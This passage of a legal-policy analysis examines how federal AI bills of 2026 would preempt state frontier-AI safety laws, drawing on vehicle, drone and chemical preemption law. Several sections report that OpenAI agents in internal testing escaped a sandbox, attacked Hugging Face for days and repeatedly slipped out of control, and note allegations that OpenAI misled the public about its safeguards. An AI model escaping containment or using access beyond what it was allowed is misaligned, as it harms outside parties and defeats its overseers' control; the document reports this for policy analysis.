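The House's main transportation package did not include the passenger-car bill. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress in July to add a voluntary pilot program with "preemptive authority" over state laws. But the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* called legislation on passenger robotaxis unlikely in this Congress. Neither the SELF DRIVE Act nor BUILD America 250 appears to have become law as of early December 2026.

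### What NHTSA can do without a new statute

NHTSA is working on its first standards for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million project by an industry standards group. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* presents the project as a step toward a single national standard.

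Standards the industry group publishes by itself cannot preempt state law unless Congress acts, as the Eno Center says. But if NHTSA adopted one as a binding federal safety standard, the 1966 statute would displace any different state standard on the same aspect of performance, with no further action by Congress. Until then, states would keep their rules. The September strategy is guidance, so it changes nothing by itself, and it leaves licensing, registration and traffic enforcement to the states.

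Federal design rules apply even where a state welcomes driverless cars. In July NHTSA gave Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, a temporary exemption to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year without conventional driving controls. Tesla had deployed its Cybercab in Austin without seeking such an exemption, and by September NHTSA was investigating whether the car met federal standards (Bode (2026)).

### Federal control of the air

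Authority over drones is divided differently, because federal law regulates flying itself. Fu and Phillips-Robins trace the modern system to 1958, when Congress created what became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft operating under separate flight rules. Under federal statute, the United States has "exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. In *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973), the Supreme Court relied on the breadth of federal aviation law to strike down a city's ban on jets taking off at night.

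Low-flying drones complicate this claim. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), military planes flying 83 feet above a North Carolina farmer's land had frightened his chickens to death. The Supreme Court held that a landowner owns at least as much of the space above the ground as he can occupy or use. Most small drones must stay below 400 feet, where the federal interest in air safety overlaps with state property and privacy law.

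In a December 2015 fact sheet, the FAA warned against a "patchwork quilt" of state and local restrictions. It wrote that city bans on drone flights, or state requirements for safety equipment and pilot training, would probably be preempted. States could still require police to get a warrant before using drones for surveillance, or ban the use of drones for voyeurism and hunting. In an updated fact sheet in July 2023, the FAA said that states could not regulate aviation safety or the efficient use of airspace, but could generally regulate other matters, such as where drones take off and land. State laws were more likely to be preempted if they affected commercial operators. Like the FDA's preamble in *Wyeth*, these fact sheets do not bind a court.

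### Newton and Texas

Michael Singer, a doctor and certified drone pilot, challenged a 2016 ordinance in his hometown of Newton, Massachusetts. The ordinance required drone owners to register with the city. It also banned flights below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission, flights over city property without the city's permission, and flights beyond the operator's sight.

A federal judge struck down all four provisions in *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017). The FAA had recognized a role for states and cities in regulating drones, so the court did not accept that federal law occupies the entire field. But Newton banned flights below 400 feet without permission, and federal rules generally barred small drones from flying any higher, so a pilot without permission had almost nowhere to fly. The city's registration rule conflicted with a federal registration system that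 the FAA meant to be exclusive, and its requirement that pilots keep their drones in sight did not allow for federal waivers. Newton could still enforce the parts of the ordinance that Singer had not challenged.

Texas had more success with a 2013 law that restricts using drones to take pictures of people or private property for surveillance. The law also bans low flights over prisons, large sports venues and critical infrastructure such as refineries. Journalists sued, and a district judge held that the restrictions violated the First Amendment. The Fifth Circuit reversed in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2023). It also rejected the journalists' preemption argument, because federal drone rules anticipate some state regulation, particularly to protect privacy and critical infrastructure.

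The two rulings can be partly reconciled by the scope of the restrictions. Newton's covered nearly the whole city, while Texas's protected particular places and interests. But a Texas ban on flying below 400 feet over a refinery is an altitude restriction, which the FAA had told states to avoid. A state seems to have some room to control where drones fly if it gives a reason other than air safety.

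### Bills on local drone rules

Congress has considered both limiting and protecting state authority over drones. In April 2016 the Senate passed an aviation bill, 95 to 3, that would have preempted state and local laws on drones' design, manufacture, testing and operation, including altitude and flight paths. The shorter law that Congress enacted that July omitted the provision. A bipartisan group of senators then proposed the Drone Federalism Act of 2017, which would have protected reasonable state and local limits on flights below 200 feet. Senator Mike Lee later proposed giving states and cities zoning power over much of the same airspace. Congress enacted none of these proposals, so courts have had to decide case by case which state and local drone laws are preempted.

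Differing city rules would matter more for drones that deliver packages over several cities, because a company might be unable to plan a lawful route if each city could set its own minimum altitude. Under Part 107, the FAA's 2016 rule for small drones, pilots must be able to see the aircraft throughout the flight unless they have a waiver. In 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to write a general rule for flights beyond the operator's sight. The proposed rule, published in August 2025 as Part 108, would let companies fly drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds at or below 400 feet under new permits and certificates. Manufacturers would have to declare that their drones met accepted technical standards, a requirement similar to the safety case in the car bills.

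### How the two systems compare

| | Driverless cars | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Control of design | NHTSA sets vehicle standards. States may enforce identical ones. | The FAA claims control of safety equipment, although small drones under Part 107 need no airworthiness certificate. |
| Control of use | States license vehicles and enforce traffic laws. | The FAA controls flight. States can regulate privacy, trespass and launch sites. |
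| Before a federal standard exists | States may set their own performance standards. | The FAA says states may not regulate air safety. Courts have accepted only part of its broader claim. |

States may have more influence over how aircraft are designed than over how they are flown. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), the widow of a pilot who died when his Cessna lost power sued under state law over the design of its engine. The Third Circuit, which treats air safety as a field reserved for federal law, held that the field did not include product design, so federal certification of the engine did not automatically bar her lawsuit.

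The division between federal and state control therefore depends on where national uniformity matters. A plane can cross state lines in a single flight, and two pilots following different traffic rules could collide. A robotaxi can follow different traffic rules in San Francisco and Phoenix, but its manufacturer would struggle to build a different braking system for each city. Training a frontier model is more like building the car than driving it. Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest separating AI development from deployment as "one natural place to start." Federal officials would take more responsibility for development because they have the relevant technical and national security expertise.

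### Whether a frontier model can be divided this way

Separating control of design from control of use would work reasonably well for many state AI laws. A state can forbid an employer to use a discriminatory hiring tool, or punish someone who makes a fake nude image, without telling a developer how to train its model. If a company uses a chatbot to advise patients, the state can regulate the advice as it regulates other medical services.

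This division works much less well for catastrophic risk, because a frontier model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing. A state that could regulate only public use might have blocked its residents from using a released product, but that would not have stopped those models.

Training and use can also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks, such as writing and running programs, and adjusts the model's weights according to the results. The model is therefore acting while the company is still building it. A developer may also have one model write code for training the next. The company could call this development, and a state could equally call it the use of a powerful AI system within its borders.

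The rules for driverless cars suggest one way to divide authority over AI development. A prototype's design is mainly a federal matter, but California requires a permit to test the car on public roads. A company doesn't need that permit to test on its own closed track. By analogy, California could leave an isolated training run to federal officials but regulate one in which the model can reach other people's computers, because that kind of development directly exposes outsiders to the model's actions.

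A car does not usually leave a locked test site on its own, but a model may get out of a test environment that its developer believed was closed, as OpenAI's did. If California had to wait until the model reached an outside network, its authority would begin only after the precautions had failed. SB 53 instead requires developers to describe beforehand how they will manage risks from internal use and protect model weights from theft.

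Those precautions do not fit easily into either category. Keeping thieves out of a server room is neither part of a model's design nor a way of using the model. The precautions are closer to factory safety measures. A state fire code can apply to a car plant even though federal officials set the standards for the cars it makes, because a fire could kill workers and neighbors. Similarly, California has an interest in how a company in San Francisco contains a dangerous model, whether or not the company ever sells access to it.

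A developer could reply that containment rules affect the product much more than a fire code affects a car. If California required the developer to disconnect every model from the internet during training, it might be unable to train an agent that browses the web, and customers in every state would get a less capable model. That would be a strong argument for a single federal rule on containment, but it is a weaker argument against SB 53's reporting duties, because telling California about a theft that led to a death does not change how the model works.

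The reach of the 2026 AI bills depends heavily on how they define "development." If Congress reserved only "design" to federal officials, California could plausibly keep requiring incident reports about stolen model weights. That requirement could be preempted if Congress reserved all "development," including testing, security and internal use.

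## What the federal bills of 2026 would displace

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) later wrote two proposals whose preemption clauses would affect SB 53 differently. By early December, the three most ambitious bills on frontier AI would all have left stricter state laws in place. None of these bills or proposals has become law.

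### The White House framework of March

The framework contains the recommendations to Congress that Executive Order 14365 called for. It recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and, separately, that states not regulate AI development. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to consumers or children, their zoning power over data centers, and control of their own use of AI. The framework proposes few duties for frontier developers in exchange and recommends against creating a new federal AI regulator.

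If Congress used "undue burden" as the legal test, judges would have to decide whether each state law was too burdensome. This inquiry would resemble the *Pike* test under the dormant Commerce Clause. SB 53 might pass, since publishing a safety plan costs little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. It would do much worse under the recommendation on development, because many of the precautions it covers apply while a developer is still building a model.

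### The Great American AI Act draft of June

Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft offered much more federal oversight than the White House had. Bullock explains in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, much as SB 53 does. Federally licensed independent auditors would have judged whether each company's precautions were adequate. The draft also authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that would have run the program.

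In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." It exempted generally applicable laws and "post-deployment activities." It defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, adjusting the model's weights and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy.

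Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, mainly because it would have let federal officials write detailed rules. California cannot easily make a developer publish a useful safety framework. Bullock's example is xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a document that describes its precautions only in general terms. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for such documents. Bullock still concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because its preemption clause was too broad.

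### How courts read a preemption phrase

No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so a court would have to compare it with phrases that judges have already interpreted. The broadest of these is "related to," which appears in the airline and trucking statutes.

In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the Airline Deregulation Act barred state attorneys general from applying their general consumer protection laws to airline fare advertisements. The Court read the Act's phrase "relating to" rates to cover any state action with a connection with or reference to rates. In *Rowe v. New Hampshire Motor Transport Association* (2008), it held that a similar clause for trucking barred a Maine law requiring tobacco retailers to use delivery companies that checked the buyer's age. The law was addressed to retailers, but in effect dictated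 how delivery companies did their work.

The trucking clause, however, covers only laws related to prices, routes or services "with respect to the transportation of property." In *Dan's City Used Cars v. Pelkey* (2013), the Supreme Court let a man sue a towing company that had disposed of his car, because his complaint concerned what happened after the towing was over.

The trucking statute also preserves states' authority over motor vehicle safety, which was at issue in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II* (2026). A tractor-trailer hit Shawn Montgomery's truck, which was stopped beside an Illinois highway. He sued C.H. Robinson, the broker that had arranged the shipment, for carelessly choosing the trucking company. Lower courts held that federal law preempted the claim. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed under the safety exception, reasoning that a duty to choose a trucking company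 carefully concerns the trucks that will be on the road.

*Montgomery* shows that an exception can matter as much as the preemption clause. The June draft had no comparable exception for state authority over AI safety. With one, California could have argued that SB 53 was a safety law and therefore outside the ban.

"Specifically regulating" is narrower than "related to," but Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as what it says. Bullock relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and federal law barred states from adding to federal rules on slaughterhouse operations. California argued that it was regulating sales, but the Supreme Court held that the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses.

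On that approach, Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly have displaced several laws besides the three frontier statutes:

- Texas's ban on developing AI systems with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material.
- AB 2013, California's training data transparency law.
- The act with which Colorado replaced its original AI law.

State rules on children's use of chatbots might have been preempted too. An Idaho law, for example, applies to companies that operate chatbots, but some of those companies might be able to comply only by retraining the model, which counts as development.

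Bullock acknowledges that the cases involve broader clauses. A judge could reasonably hold that "specifically" requires development to be the particular target of a law, in which case the Idaho law would not be preempted. The frontier statutes would still have been at risk, since a duty to publish and follow a framework for testing models is aimed at development. Incident reporting is less clear. If thieves stole the weights of a model that was already on sale and someone died as a result, California could argue that a report about the theft concerned a post-deployment event. It could not make that argument if the model had never been deployed.

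### Reactions to the June draft

Some commentators thought the draft would displace only the three frontier laws. Bullock would have considered that a very reasonable trade, with strong federal rules replacing state rules on the same subjects, and urged the sponsors to amend the text to make that limit clear. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override even the state laws on large models, a reading that is hard to reconcile with the draft's wording.

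Bullock worried more about laws that states have not yet passed. California, New York and Illinois meant their laws as a starting point, and as models become more dangerous, states may enact rules that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. A three-year ban would have blocked many of those laws through 2029.

Other critics rejected any such trade. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told the Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." Haworth also said it gave up child safety and civil rights laws for nothing. That second complaint is too strong on frontier safety, where the draft offered more than any state had. But the draft had no child safety provisions to make up for the child safety laws it put at risk.

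### The FRONTIER Act of July

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the proposal and introduced it in late July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives larger developers more duties.

| Developer | Threshold over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
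|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | None beyond the computing threshold | Publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent compliance auditor every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by a federally licensed verification organization |

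The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless renewed. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a model because of such a risk, so the government could not use export controls for that purpose.

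The federal incident rule is broader than California's because a theft of model weights or a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. So OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack to the Commerce Department.

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law "that imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The bill has no three-year limit. It exempts generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, most rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and a state's own use of AI. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports, and they could sue developers for violating many of the federal duties.

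This wording would preserve many of the laws on Bullock's list, such as Texas's ban, which does not require disclosures, audits or incident reports. The wording would also leave room for state laws much stricter than SB 53. If California required developers to disconnect models from the internet during dangerous tests, the rule would govern conduct, which is not one of the three subjects. A developer could still argue that the rule obstructed the federal scheme, as Honda successfully did in *Geier*, but section 9 would not settle that question.

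The bill would still create some gaps in oversight. Section 9 has no separate effective date, so preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have at least a year to publish a federal framework and hire a compliance auditor. If the President signed the bill on January 15, 2027, California might lose its power to enforce SB 53's framework requirement that day, while the federal requirement would not apply until January 15, 2028.

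Section 9 also protects anyone who builds an AI model, including developers too small to need a federal framework. A company that trained a frontier model, earned $600 million last year and spent $900 million on AI development over three years would be a large developer under all three state laws but not under the federal bill. It therefore might not have to publish any safety framework. The federal bill would reach further in other cases. A start-up that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI development over the three years would need a federal framework, although the states' main duties would not apply to it.

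The incident-reporting provision is also broader than the sponsors suggest. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," without expressly requiring a catastrophic risk. A company that makes diagnostic software could cite it against a state law requiring reports of misdiagnoses. The state could answer that the provision's heading refers to "frontier AI" and that its examples are all serious events.

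### What "new" does to laws already in force

Section 9 bars "new" obligations without saying what they must be newer than. Three readings are possible:

- *Later in time.* States could keep the laws they had when Congress acted but could not add to them. All three frontier laws would survive if the relevant date were the day a governor signed them. If it were the day each duty began, the answer would depend on when the bill passed. A bill signed in February 2027 would preserve Illinois's reporting rules, which begin on January 1, but not its audits, which begin in 2028.
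- *Additional to federal duties.* A state could enforce a duty that matched a federal one, as the Supreme Court allowed for pesticide labels in *Bates*. Illinois's audit rule might survive because the federal bill describes its own compliance audit in nearly the same terms.
- *Created specifically for AI.* All three frontier laws would lose their main duties, while older duties, such as the duty not to deceive customers, would continue.

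The sponsors seem to have meant the third reading or something close to it. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause is "aimed at" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But Congress would not vote on the summary, and a judge who focused on the text might give it little weight.

The states would have a good textual argument, because the word "new" would have no effect if section 9 displaced every state obligation on the three subjects, and courts try to avoid such readings. A developer could reply that "new" distinguishes AI rules from older general duties, but the bill already protects general laws in a separate exception. In the developer's favor, section 9 bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and Congress usually gives a cutoff date when it wants to preserve existing laws. The outcome is hard to predict, and the sponsors could have avoided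 the dispute by naming the laws or adding a cutoff date.

### The sponsors' defense and the November bills

Supporters of the July bill said it would replace conflicting state rules with a single standard. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called it "a targeted bill with clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards," in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Obernolte. The narrower preemption clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because its clause reached too far, but later endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the revision but did not accept it as it stood.

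The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the floor.

On November 19 Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that treats federal law as a floor. Two stronger proposals followed within about two weeks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, which the article calls "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

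The bills differ in what they would require of developers. Trahan's revision is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

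The technology industry still wants a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the Computer & Communications Industry Association as leading that effort after defeats in the Senate and in Connecticut. The White House framework is the closest of the 2026 texts to the industry's position, but Congress has not enacted it either.

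### The three state laws under each text

The table assumes that Congress enacts each text as written. For the July bill, it also assumes that "new" covers existing AI laws, as the sponsors seem to have intended.

| Federal text | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Would lose its framework duty and probably its reports on internal risks | Same as California | Same as California, and would lose its audits |
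| June draft | Would lose its framework duty for three years; incident reports on released models are open to argument | Same as California; the ownership filing is open to argument | Same as New York, and would lose its audits for three years |
| July FRONTIER Act | Would lose its public disclosures and incident reports; would probably keep its employee protections | Would lose its disclosures and incident reports; the ownership filing is open to argument | Would also lose its audits; would probably keep its employee protections |
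| November revision, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Would keep any duty stronger than the federal one | Same as California | Same as California, including its audits if they are stronger than the federal ones |

The July bill may not displace the ownership filing, because a company's address is unrelated to catastrophic risk. But New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without a current filing, and section 9 bars states from requiring "registration" in connection with outside verification. A developer could argue that the filing is such a registration.

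### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two state laws that were not written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code section lets public officials act against a public nuisance.

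California alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

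Probably none of the federal texts would preempt the claim that OpenAI deceived the public. The White House framework, the June draft and the July bill all preserve general laws, and the November bills do not displace stronger state law. This is the main difference from *Morales*, where the airline statute had no exception for general consumer protection law and so preempted it.

The claims about unsafe testing face a greater risk of preemption. Under the White House framework, OpenAI could argue that a court order on how it tests unreleased models would let California regulate AI development. It could make the same argument under the June draft, but the exception for general laws would give California a strong answer, because the nuisance law applies to a leaking chemical plant as much as to an AI company.

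Under the July bill, the outcome could depend on what the judge ordered, because Section 9 covers a state "order" as well as a statute. An order to isolate test environments from the internet would fall outside the section's three subjects. An order to hire an outside monitor or report every future escape to the attorney general would look much more like a new obligation on auditing or incident reporting. California would rely on the exception for general laws, which also covers orders, but only those that "do not target" AI developers. OpenAI could argue that an order naming it targets an AI developer. California's reading seems better, because every court order names a defendant, and the exception would protect very little if naming one counted as targeting.

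The Unfair Competition Law also lets a plaintiff sue over violations of other laws. If California used it to enforce SB 53, that part of the case would fail wherever federal law displaced SB 53. The incident-reporting rule would be little help anyway. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this hack.

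Four nonprofits had filed a more ambitious suit under the same law days earlier. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The nonprofits want the court to stop further development of the most advanced models. That order would be far harder to fit within the June draft's exception for general laws than an order to fix OpenAI's test environment, because it would decide whether companies could develop such models at all.

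California has had trouble getting information from OpenAI under general law. Bonta's office says it subpoenaed OpenAI after the hack and received mostly public material, blog posts and redacted messages. A reporting law that defined incidents more broadly would have required OpenAI to tell the state about such escapes without a subpoena. The July bill would have created that duty in federal law and let Bonta opt in to receive the reports. It would probably also have stopped California from imposing a similar duty.

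## Statutory designs that keep frontier AI oversight in force

Congress could replace SB 53 with a strong federal law and still leave frontier developers without oversight, in any of four ways:

- State law ends before the federal rules begin.
- The federal agency never writes the rules, or never enforces them.
- A later administration weakens the rules.
- A new hazard appears that the federal rules don't cover, and states may no longer act on it.

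Congress faced similar problems in 2016, when it rewrote the preemption section of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on industrial chemicals. Preemption was contentious in the negotiations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA’s Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026). The resulting section contains most of the mechanisms an AI bill would need.

### Preemption that waits for the federal rule

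The simplest way to avoid an initial gap in oversight is to keep state law in force until the federal rule takes effect. Under the chemicals law, a state can keep enforcing its restriction on a chemical until the EPA's action on that chemical takes effect. The vehicle safety statute similarly displaces state standards only when a federal one is "in effect."

An AI bill could apply this trigger to each duty separately. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules on the minimum contents of safety frameworks, the licensing of verification organizations, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. With separate triggers, a finished rule on frameworks would displace California's framework duty but leave Illinois's audit requirement in place until a federal audit system was running.

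The trigger for preemption also affects whether companies want the agency to act quickly. A developer that dislikes regulation gains from delay if state law ends when the President signs the bill, but it has a reason to press the agency to finish if state law stays in force until the federal rule takes effect. It might also press for a quick rule with little substance, so the bill should specify what a rule must contain before it can displace state law.

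The drawback is that developers have to comply with state law for a while and then switch. A company might pay to set up an Illinois audit and then have to change its procedures months later.

### A federal agency that finishes a year late

Suppose the President signs a bill on February 1, 2027, that gives Commerce 180 days, until July 31, to write rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and audits. No federal duty applies until those rules take effect. Commerce is a year late, so the rules take effect on August 1, 2028.

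The table shows what a large developer operating in all three states would have to do under three versions of the bill. The first ends the state duties when the President signs it. The second ends them when the federal rules take effect. The third suspends them at signing but revives them if Commerce misses its deadline. The table leaves out smaller duties, such as transparency reports.

| Months | State law ends at signing | State law ends when federal rules begin | State law suspended, then revived |
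|---|---|---|---|
| February to July 2027 | No duties | Frameworks in California and New York; incident reports to all three states | No duties |
| August to December 2027 | No duties | Frameworks in California and New York; incident reports to all three states | Frameworks in California and New York; incident reports to all three states |
| January to July 2028 | No duties | Frameworks and incident reports in all three states; Illinois audit | Frameworks and incident reports in all three states; Illinois audit |
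| August 2028 onward | Federal framework, incident reports and audit | Federal framework, incident reports and audit | Federal framework, incident reports and audit |

The first version leaves an 18-month gap, 12 months of which are due to the agency's lateness. The second leaves no gap, and the third leaves a gap of six months. If thieves stole a model's weights in May 2027 and someone died as a result, the developer would have to tell state officials only under the second version. If the theft happened in October, the developer would have to tell them under both the second and third versions.

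A long wait for federal rules is harmless if state law stays in force in the meantime. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act its biggest problem, but California could enforce SB 53 during the delay because the Act would not preempt stronger state laws.

### Reviving state power when an agency misses a deadline

The chemicals law already has a revival provision. Once the EPA defines the scope of its risk evaluation for a high-priority chemical, states may not adopt new restrictions on that chemical, although they can keep enforcing existing ones. The EPA calls this "pause preemption." The pause ends when the agency publishes its evaluation or its deadline passes, whichever comes first.

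In May 2026, Bloomberg Law reported that the EPA had missed a key deadline, which restored states' power to regulate more than a dozen chemicals. Few states had developed such rules, so most still had to write them, which can take years.

Revival would work faster for the frontier AI laws because the statutes already exist. California probably would not have to pass SB 53 again. In *Rahrer* (1891), the Supreme Court let Kansas enforce its existing liquor law once Congress removed the obstacle to it. But during a suspension that might prove permanent, California would have to keep an office ready to receive reports. The bill should also specify whether a developer must report, after the revival, an incident it discovered during the suspension, because the first case after the revival would otherwise be about that question.

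Congress could also write the fallback duties itself. A federal law on asbestos in schools has a section titled "Requirements if EPA fails to promulgate regulations" (U.S. Code, 2015). If the agency had been late, school districts would have had to inspect for asbestos and manage it under the terms of the statute. An AI bill could similarly require developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and to report incidents as the statute defines them, until Commerce finished its rules. This would keep a single national standard in place even if the agency failed to act. But Congress would have to write duties clear enough for companies to follow without an agency's help, on a subject where it has little experience.

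### State attorneys general as enforcers of federal law

A finished rule achieves little if federal officials never enforce it. Congress can guard against this by letting state attorneys general sue under the federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe how this approach resolved a dispute over nutrition labels around 1990. Food companies wanted national rules, while state leaders feared weak rules and distant enforcement. Congress adopted tough federal rules and let states enforce them but not change them.

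The July FRONTIER Act used the same approach. State attorneys general who opted in could have sought up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the federal transparency, reporting and verification duties. The opt-in matters because, under *Printz*, Congress cannot order them to enforce federal law.

The strength of state enforcement also depends on what the statute does when federal officials sue over the same violation. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 lets state attorneys general enforce the FTC's rules, but bars them from suing a company while the FTC has a case pending against it over the same rule. If an AI bill copied that provision, an administration friendly to a developer could block a strong state lawsuit by filing a weak federal one. The chemicals law avoids this problem by limiting penalties. Where a state requirement is identical to a federal one,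 the state may not penalize a violation for which the EPA has already assessed an adequate penalty, and the EPA may not add a penalty that takes the combined total above the federal maximum.

Shared enforcement has two drawbacks. Attorneys general in different states may read the same federal rule differently, which brings back some of the patchwork that Congress meant to end. And states can enforce only what the federal government has written, so this design doesn't help if an agency never writes a rule or later repeals it.

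### A federal floor, and who decides what is stricter

A later administration could repeal a rule, replace it with a weaker one, or shrink the group of companies it covers. The July FRONTIER Act would have let a Commerce official raise the revenue, spending and computing thresholds by rule. The official would have had to take public comments and keep covering developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. A developer's critics could also have gone to court. But a company that fell below the new thresholds would have had no federal duty, and the bill's preemption clause would still have kept states from imposing one.

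If a preemption clause applies only while a federal rule is in effect, states can regulate again when the rule is repealed, but not when it is merely weakened. A federal floor covers both cases, because states can keep or adopt stricter rules whatever federal officials do. Buzbee (2009) notes that federal regulatory schemes commonly set floors and much less often ceilings.

State and federal safety duties are harder to compare than minimum wages, where the higher figure is obvious. Suppose federal law requires developers to report stolen weights within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days but also requires reports when a model escapes a test environment. A court comparing the laws as a whole could reasonably call either one stricter, because California's deadline is longer but its law covers more incidents. If the court compared them duty by duty, the developer would report thefts to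 the federal government within 72 hours and escapes to California within 15 days, which seems more sensible.

It is sometimes unclear whether more regulation is safer. A state might require developers to publish detailed descriptions of their models' weaknesses, which would inform the public but could also help attackers. Under a bill that saves "more protective" state laws, someone would have to decide whether that law qualifies.

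Congress could let judges, a federal agency, or the state itself, subject to limited federal review, decide whether a state law is protective enough to avoid preemption. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would preserve more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported on November 29 that the full text had not been released, so it is unclear who would decide. Giving the decision to the Commerce Department would add technical expertise but let a hostile administration declare that state laws fall short.

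If an agency does get this power, Buzbee's *Preemption Hard Look Review, Regulatory Interaction, and the Quest for Stewardship and Intergenerational Equity* proposes that judges require it to take public comments, support its claims about the harm that state laws do, and address contrary evidence. Buzbee would give more latitude to an agency that had followed this process. A court using this approach would not accept a bare statement that California's reports burden innovation.

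A simpler rule would keep a state law in force unless a judge found that a developer could not obey both it and federal law. Federal health privacy rules use a broadly similar test for state breach laws. The simpler rule avoids most arguments about which law is stricter and does not depend on a friendly administration. However, developers might have to meet several compatible but different sets of duties.

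### Expiry dates

Congress can also limit how long preemption lasts. Bullock, the Institute for Law & AI researcher who criticized the June draft, points to an earlier proposal by Dean Ball that combined federal transparency duties with three years of preemption. Bullock thinks even three years may be too long and suggests two, since ChatGPT had not been released three years before that discussion.

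The preemption clause could expire in 2029 while the federal duties stayed in force. Developers would still have to meet the federal standard, and states could add to it. Congress would have to decide whether preemption had worked well enough to renew, and a state that found the federal rule too weak would know when it could act again.

If a bill stops states only from enforcing their laws, a legislature can pass one during the bar and have it ready to enforce when the bar ends. If the bill also stops states from adopting laws, a state without one has to wait until the bar expires to pass it, which could leave another gap.

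Congress may also keep renewing a temporary bar, as it did with the ban on internet access taxes before making it permanent. An expiry date therefore gives states another chance to argue their case but does not guarantee that they will get their power back. It also means developers cannot plan far ahead, because they do not know which rules will apply after that date.

### Waivers on the Clean Air Act model

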